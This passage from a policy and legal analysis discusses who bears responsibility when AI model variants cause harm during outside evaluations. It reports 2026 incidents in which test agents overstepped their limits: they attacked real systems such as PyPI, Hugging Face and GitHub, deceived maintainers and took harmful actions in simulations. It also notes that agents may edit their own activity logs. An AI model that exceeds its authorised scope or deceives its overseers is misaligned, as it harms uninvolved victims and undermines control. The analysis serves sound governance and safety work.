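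The guidance asks organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. For AISI, that would have meant considering what an agent might do with an open internet connection besides downloading tools. The directorate also recommends granting agents few permissions and using short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. It advises organisations to rehearse an emergency shutdown and use what they learn from incidents to improve later tests. AISI stopped everything within about an hour of the alert, but an evaluator with fewer staff might find in a rehearsal that a shutdown would take much longer at night or over a weekend.

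The directorate warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic's experiments support that warning, though they don't show that prompts are useless. When researchers replayed the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. Mythos 5 was harder to deter. In replays of its PyPI attack, it stopped only when researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Stating clearly which systems are off limits takes little effort and may help, but the network still has to enforce those limits.

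Newer models seem to behave better, but not reliably. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by exceeding the permitted limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Anthropic puts the rate for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at about 30%. The company is cautious about applying these results to the real world because the models were in fact in a simulation. AISI (2026) points out that an evaluation environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

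Securing an evaluation environment is becoming harder as models get better at breaking into networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift* reports that by December AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards disabled, on its hardest cyber range. The range had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke in every time they completed a run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The NCSC cautions that the range wasn't a perfect copy of a live company network and that the results don't show a model could evade a capable security team. Even so, an evaluator can no longer assume an environment is secure just because its staff know of no way out.

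## Who answers for a variant once another organisation runs it

In AISI's July test, Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the models, AISI supplied the machines the agents acted from, and the people the agents tried to trick had not consented. The attempts failed, but if one had succeeded, it isn't clear who would have had to compensate the victim. No court appears to have ruled on a case of this kind.

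Responsibility for an incident involves four questions: who has to prevent the harm, who has to report it, who pays for it and who explains it to the public. The answers may differ even within one incident. Three invented cases show how:

- Leaked weights: a developer gives an evaluator a copy of a helpful-only model. A thief copies it from the evaluator's servers and uses it to break into a hospital's network.
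- Stolen account: the variant stays on the developer's servers. A thief steals the evaluator's access key and uses the variant for the same break-in.
- Stray agent: the variant stays on the developer's servers, but its commands take effect on the evaluator's machines. During a test it breaks into the hospital's network, though nobody told it to.

### What testing agreements can settle

A developer and an evaluator can divide most of these duties by contract. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and agreed rules of engagement among the available legal safeguards. But OpenAI's published excerpts cover confidentiality and publication. No published agreement between a developer and a government institute appears to specify who would compensate a third party for harm.

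Whatever the two sides agree, the hospital can still sue either of them. Their contract can only decide which of them bears the cost in the end, usually through an indemnity, a promise to cover the other's losses. A small non-profit could promise to cover a huge loss without being able to pay. An American agency may be able to pay but is limited in what it can promise, because the Antideficiency Act forbids federal officials to commit money that Congress hasn't provided. The Supreme Court noted in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) that this generally rules out open-ended indemnities. A British department can give an open-ended indemnity, but normally needs the Treasury's approval if the indemnity is unusual.

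Insurance could cover part of the gap, but some insurers want to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly whether to let them.

An agent can also break a contract with an outside company. GitHub confirmed that the agents in AISI's test had violated its terms of service, and the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks such a breach may be the most immediate basis for a legal claim. But the agents had used invented identities, so it's debatable who had agreed to those terms.

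### Negligence

To win damages for negligence, the hospital would have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable organisation would have, and so caused the hospital's loss. Under strict liability, it wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, considers strict liability unlikely under current US law if courts see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, claimants would have to prove fault in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while standards are still emerging.

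American judges sometimes use a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that closing a test network costs $20,000 and would remove a 2% chance of a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000, so leaving the network open would be careless. An evaluator's argument that the probability is tiny would be much weaker now than before July 2026, when nobody had seen an agent attack strangers during a test.

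An evaluator could argue, as AISI does, that its settings were common practice. This would help its defence, but it could still be liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not providing working radios, although most of the industry didn't provide them either. AISI's admission that it had not revisited its judgement about internet access quickly enough helps other evaluators, but a claimant could quote it against AISI.

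If weights leak or someone steals an account, the hospital's loss may result from a criminal's decision as well as the evaluator's carelessness. Courts are often reluctant to make one party pay for another's deliberate crime, but they are more willing when the defendant was in charge of the wrongdoer. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), boys from a British youth prison damaged a yacht after the officers guarding them had gone to bed, and the House of Lords held that the government could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care. An AI agent that escapes the evaluator's control resembles those boys more than a thief does, because the evaluator was in charge of it, though no court appears to have made the comparison.

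The hospital might also struggle to recover the cost of its investigation, because English and American courts limit negligence claims for purely financial loss. The EU's product-liability directive, which applies from December 2026, makes it easier for people to claim for harm from defective commercial software, but it probably won't help with a test variant that the developer never put on the market.

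If both the developer and the evaluator were careless, a court could divide the cost between them. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share. She also thinks courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances without examining the model, as they might if a self-driving car ran a red light.

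### Computer-misuse law

A thief who uses a variant to break into a hospital's network commits a crime under American and British law. The law is harder to apply when an agent strays into the network, because no person meant to enter it.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that companies could still be liable under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They think a prosecutor could call it reckless to disable a capable model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to outside networks. They acknowledge that no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

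The wording of the law makes their argument difficult. The provision they rely on requires that a person "intentionally" accessed a computer without authorisation and recklessly caused damage as a result, so recklessness about the access is not enough. A prosecutor would have to argue that someone who deliberately sets an agent to hack a mock network also intends its access to a real one.

Cohen and colleagues cite two earlier cases, but neither fits well. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university and military computers. He had designed it to enter other people's machines, whereas AISI and Anthropic wanted their agents to attack only test targets. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that had allegedly damaged a car's system. Porsche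 had meant to send the update to that car, even if it hadn't meant to cause damage.

The act also lets victims sue for damages, but not for the negligent design of software. A developer could use this exception if the hospital blamed the model's training. It would probably be less useful to an evaluator accused of running an unsafe test.

In June 2026 an executive order directed the US Attorney General to prioritise cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers. This may lead to more prosecutions, but it doesn't change what prosecutors have to prove. Cohen and colleagues, whose firm sells advice on these risks, advise companies to record each decision to reduce a model's safeguards, including the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved it. The advice is still sensible, because these details could help rebut a charge of recklessness and would fit easily into a custody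 record.

Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence only if they know that the access or interference is unauthorised. An evaluator who believed that its agent was attacking only a mock network would lack that knowledge. The act also doesn't give victims a right to sue, so a British hospital would probably have to sue for negligence.

### Suing a government institute

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people claim for the negligence of federal employees if a private person would be liable for the same conduct. But under *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the government keeps its immunity if officials had a choice and that choice involved considerations of policy.

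Giving an agent internet access to make a test realistic might count as such a choice, but ignoring a mandatory security rule wouldn't. An institute with strict written procedures could therefore be easier to sue than one with none. The act also doesn't cover negligence by independent contractors, so a victim would usually have to sue the company that built a faulty cyber range.

A developer whose weights leaked from an American agency might have a better chance. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), an appeals court let a drug company proceed with a claim that the Food and Drug Administration had put the company's trade secrets on a public website. But theft from an agency's servers is different from publication by the agency, and no court appears to have ruled on model weights.

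AISI is part of a British government department, so under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 people can sue the government for its employees' negligence much as they could sue a private employer. If AISI refused to return a copy of the weights, the developer might win a declaration of its rights and perhaps damages in an ordinary civil claim, but the court could not order the government to hand over the copy.

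Victims outside the country that ran the test have the weakest position. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a man in Maryland said that the Ethiopian government had infected his computer with spyware. An American appeals court held that Ethiopia was immune because part of the alleged wrong had happened abroad. An American attacked by an AI agent on AISI's machines in Britain could face the same obstacle in an American court. If the American government ran the test and the victim was injured in a foreign country, the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 wouldn't cover the injury. A victim might still be able to sue in the country that ran the test, or sue a private developer.

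### What the EU's code requires

The EU's code of practice is more specific about the developer's duties than about who pays. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says that, before release, external evaluators should have access, "as appropriate", to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". On a plain reading, a developer without a helpful-only model doesn't have to make one for outsiders, though a separate term commits it to state-of-the-art elicitation.

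The developer also has to consider how such access could endanger the model's security and take appropriate measures during the evaluation. Evaluators must have relevant expertise and security protocols, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they receive. The developer can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator.

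Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer should give "an adequate number" of evaluators free access after release, including access to the version with the fewest mitigations. The developer can do this through an interface, on its own premises, on hardware it provides, or by publishing the weights. If it provides hardware, a copy of the weights could be in the evaluator's building on a machine the developer still owns.

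A developer that signs the code has to protect a model until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them, unless a more capable model is already free to download. The developer therefore still has to protect a copy after giving it to an evaluator. The evaluator isn't a party to the code, so its duties come mainly from its contract with the developer.

The developer also has to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Both deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved. If weights leak from an evaluator, the developer may not know until the evaluator tells it, so their contract should require the evaluator to warn the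 developer immediately. Under the code, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

### When the Commission is the evaluator

The AI Act also lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, but it must consult the board of national representatives first. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the Office may do this only to check compliance when the information already requested from the developer isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU.

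*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out what access to a model the European Commission can demand. The Commission's decision must specify the means, conditions and deadline for access, which must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It can ask for an interface, source code, the weights, the servers that host the model, or the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Access can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. The regulation doesn't mention helpful-only models by name, but it bars developers from imposing constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation, and a model's refusals could do that.

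The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the Commission's access, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. As with an enclave, this secrecy could hide a theft, so the Commission would have to keep its own log.

If the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to check their security protocols and any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. It can dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information. The EU's treaties also require the Union to compensate for damage caused by its institutions or staff, but the courts haven't applied that rule to a leaked model, and a claim could be more complicated if a contractor made the mistake.

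### Could fine-tuning make an evaluator a provider?

Fine-tuning a model for ordinary testing almost certainly doesn't make an evaluator a provider under the AI Act, a role that carries extensive duties. A provider of a general-purpose model develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. An evaluator that trains a variant, tests it and deletes it hasn't supplied it to anyone.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text), so fine-tuning a model of one trillion parameters on ten million tokens would take about 6 × 10^19 operations, or about 1/55,000 of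 the threshold.

An evaluator that published or sold its variant would have a weaker case, although small-scale training would still be far below that threshold. No court appears to have ruled on this. If the evaluator isn't a provider, only the original developer has a provider's duties, even if the evaluator has trained a more dangerous variant on its own machines.

### American state laws and the British debate

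Laws in California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". All three define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A developer therefore wouldn't have to report a theft of weights under this definition before anyone was hurt.

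The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to bring it out, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the Hugging Face break-in arguably didn't qualify. AISI's incident fits even less well, because the agent tried to deceive a software maintainer, not Anthropic, and did so from AISI's machines. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows.

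A law that requires audits affects custody only if the auditor has to run the model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors and how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, but it doesn't require an outside audit. An auditor could check those claims through documents and interviews without holding a copy of the model. Arnold and Llerena think outside auditors would be well placed to gather facts after an incident, which depends more on logs than on having a copy.

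In Britain, developers give AISI access voluntarily. Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A law would have to specify whether testing covers only the base model or also an agent with tools, credentials and network access. A law that required developers to hand over a variant but did not cover the test network would not address the weakness behind AISI's July incident. The law would also need to state who pays if AISI loses the variant, since a developer compelled to share it would have less chance to negotiate an indemnity.

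### Protection for evaluators acting in good faith

Evaluators need some protection from developers who dislike their findings. Signatories of the EU code promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing a released model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators can't intentionally disrupt the service, unlawfully access private user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats. They also have to follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The terms on pre-release testing don't repeat this promise, although evaluators depend most on the developer at that stage.

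Most of these conditions concern intentional misconduct, so an evaluator who carelessly loses a key may still qualify for protection. It's unclear whether a developer's claim for the resulting loss would count as retaliation, and the promise doesn't stop the hospital from suing.

Brundage and colleagues propose "targeted safe harbors" for auditors who follow established good practice, without leaving a gap in liability. Such protection would suit an evaluator that shared keys safely, closed its test network and still suffered a sophisticated attack. It would be harder to justify for one that left a network open and unmonitored. Since 2022, US Justice Department policy has been that prosecutors shouldn't charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the policy doesn't bind private claimants.

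If the law protects the evaluator from claims by both the developer and the hospital, someone else should cover the hospital's loss. Otherwise, the hospital pays for making testing easier, even though it had no part in the testing.

### What the parties accepted in 2026

OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic blamed its first three incidents partly on a misunderstanding with Irregular, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Meta attributed an incident to a misconfiguration during Irregular's testing, eWeek reports. Irregular has acknowledged that its scenario was faulty, but the public accounts don't show exactly how it and its customers divided the job of checking the network.

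AISI accepted that its own design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". It helped GitHub remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. It also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it found the problem, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

None of them appears to have publicly accepted a legal duty to compensate victims. Hugging Face reported its break-in to law enforcement, and more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about it.

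What each organisation could explain publicly depended on the evidence it held. AISI had only summaries of the models' reasoning, which it warned might be less faithful than the original. Anthropic had full reasoning records for its own incidents. When a test is split between two organisations, each may be unable to explain the whole event alone. Investigators also need at least one log that the agent can't change, since it may edit its own public activity.

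### Three ways to assign responsibility

One position is that responsibility stays with the developer, because it made the model, profits from it and usually has the most money. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for a similar rule, strict liability, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), though he discusses AI developers generally, not outside testing. The victim would know whom to sue in all three cases. But the developer can't secure an evaluator's servers or close its test network. If it had to pay for every failure there, it might refuse access or insist on monitoring secret tests.

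Another position is that responsibility for a variant passes to whoever controls it. This fits the case of the leaked weights, because only the evaluator could have protected that copy, and the case of the stray agent, because the evaluator ran the network. The answer is less clear for the stolen account, where the evaluator controls the key but the developer controls the server. This position would also let a developer give a very dangerous variant to an evaluator with poor security and disclaim responsibility for the consequences.

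The third is that organisations share responsibility according to what each does. The table shows a proposed division, not current law, for cases where the developer supplies the variant and the evaluator runs the test.

| | Leaked weights | Stolen account | Stray agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Evaluator secures its copy; developer checks the evaluator first | Evaluator protects the key; developer limits access and watches for unusual use | Evaluator closes and monitors the network; developer warns of known dangerous behaviour |
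| Report | Evaluator tells the developer at once; developer tells regulators | Whoever notices tells the other; developer tells regulators | Evaluator tells the victim and the developer; developer tells regulators |
| Pay | Mainly the evaluator, and the developer if it chose carelessly | Divided according to fault | Mainly the evaluator, and the developer if it withheld a warning |
| Explain | Evaluator describes the theft; developer describes what the model can do | Developer describes the access; evaluator describes how it lost the key | Evaluator describes the test; developer helps explain the model's behaviour |

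This fits the incidents of 2026 best, because AISI, Irregular and Anthropic each repaired or investigated the part they had controlled. It also gives each task to the organisation that can do it most cheaply, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

Sharing responsibility works less well for compensating victims. A hospital harmed by a variant can't easily find out whether the developer withheld a warning or the evaluator left a network open, and each has a reason to blame the other. The developer could agree to compensate outsiders first and then recover the evaluator's share under their contract. A small evaluator would need insurance to cover most of its share. A government institute may be immune from the developer's claim as well as the victim's, so the two sides would need to settle before the test how much the institute can lawfully promise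 to pay.
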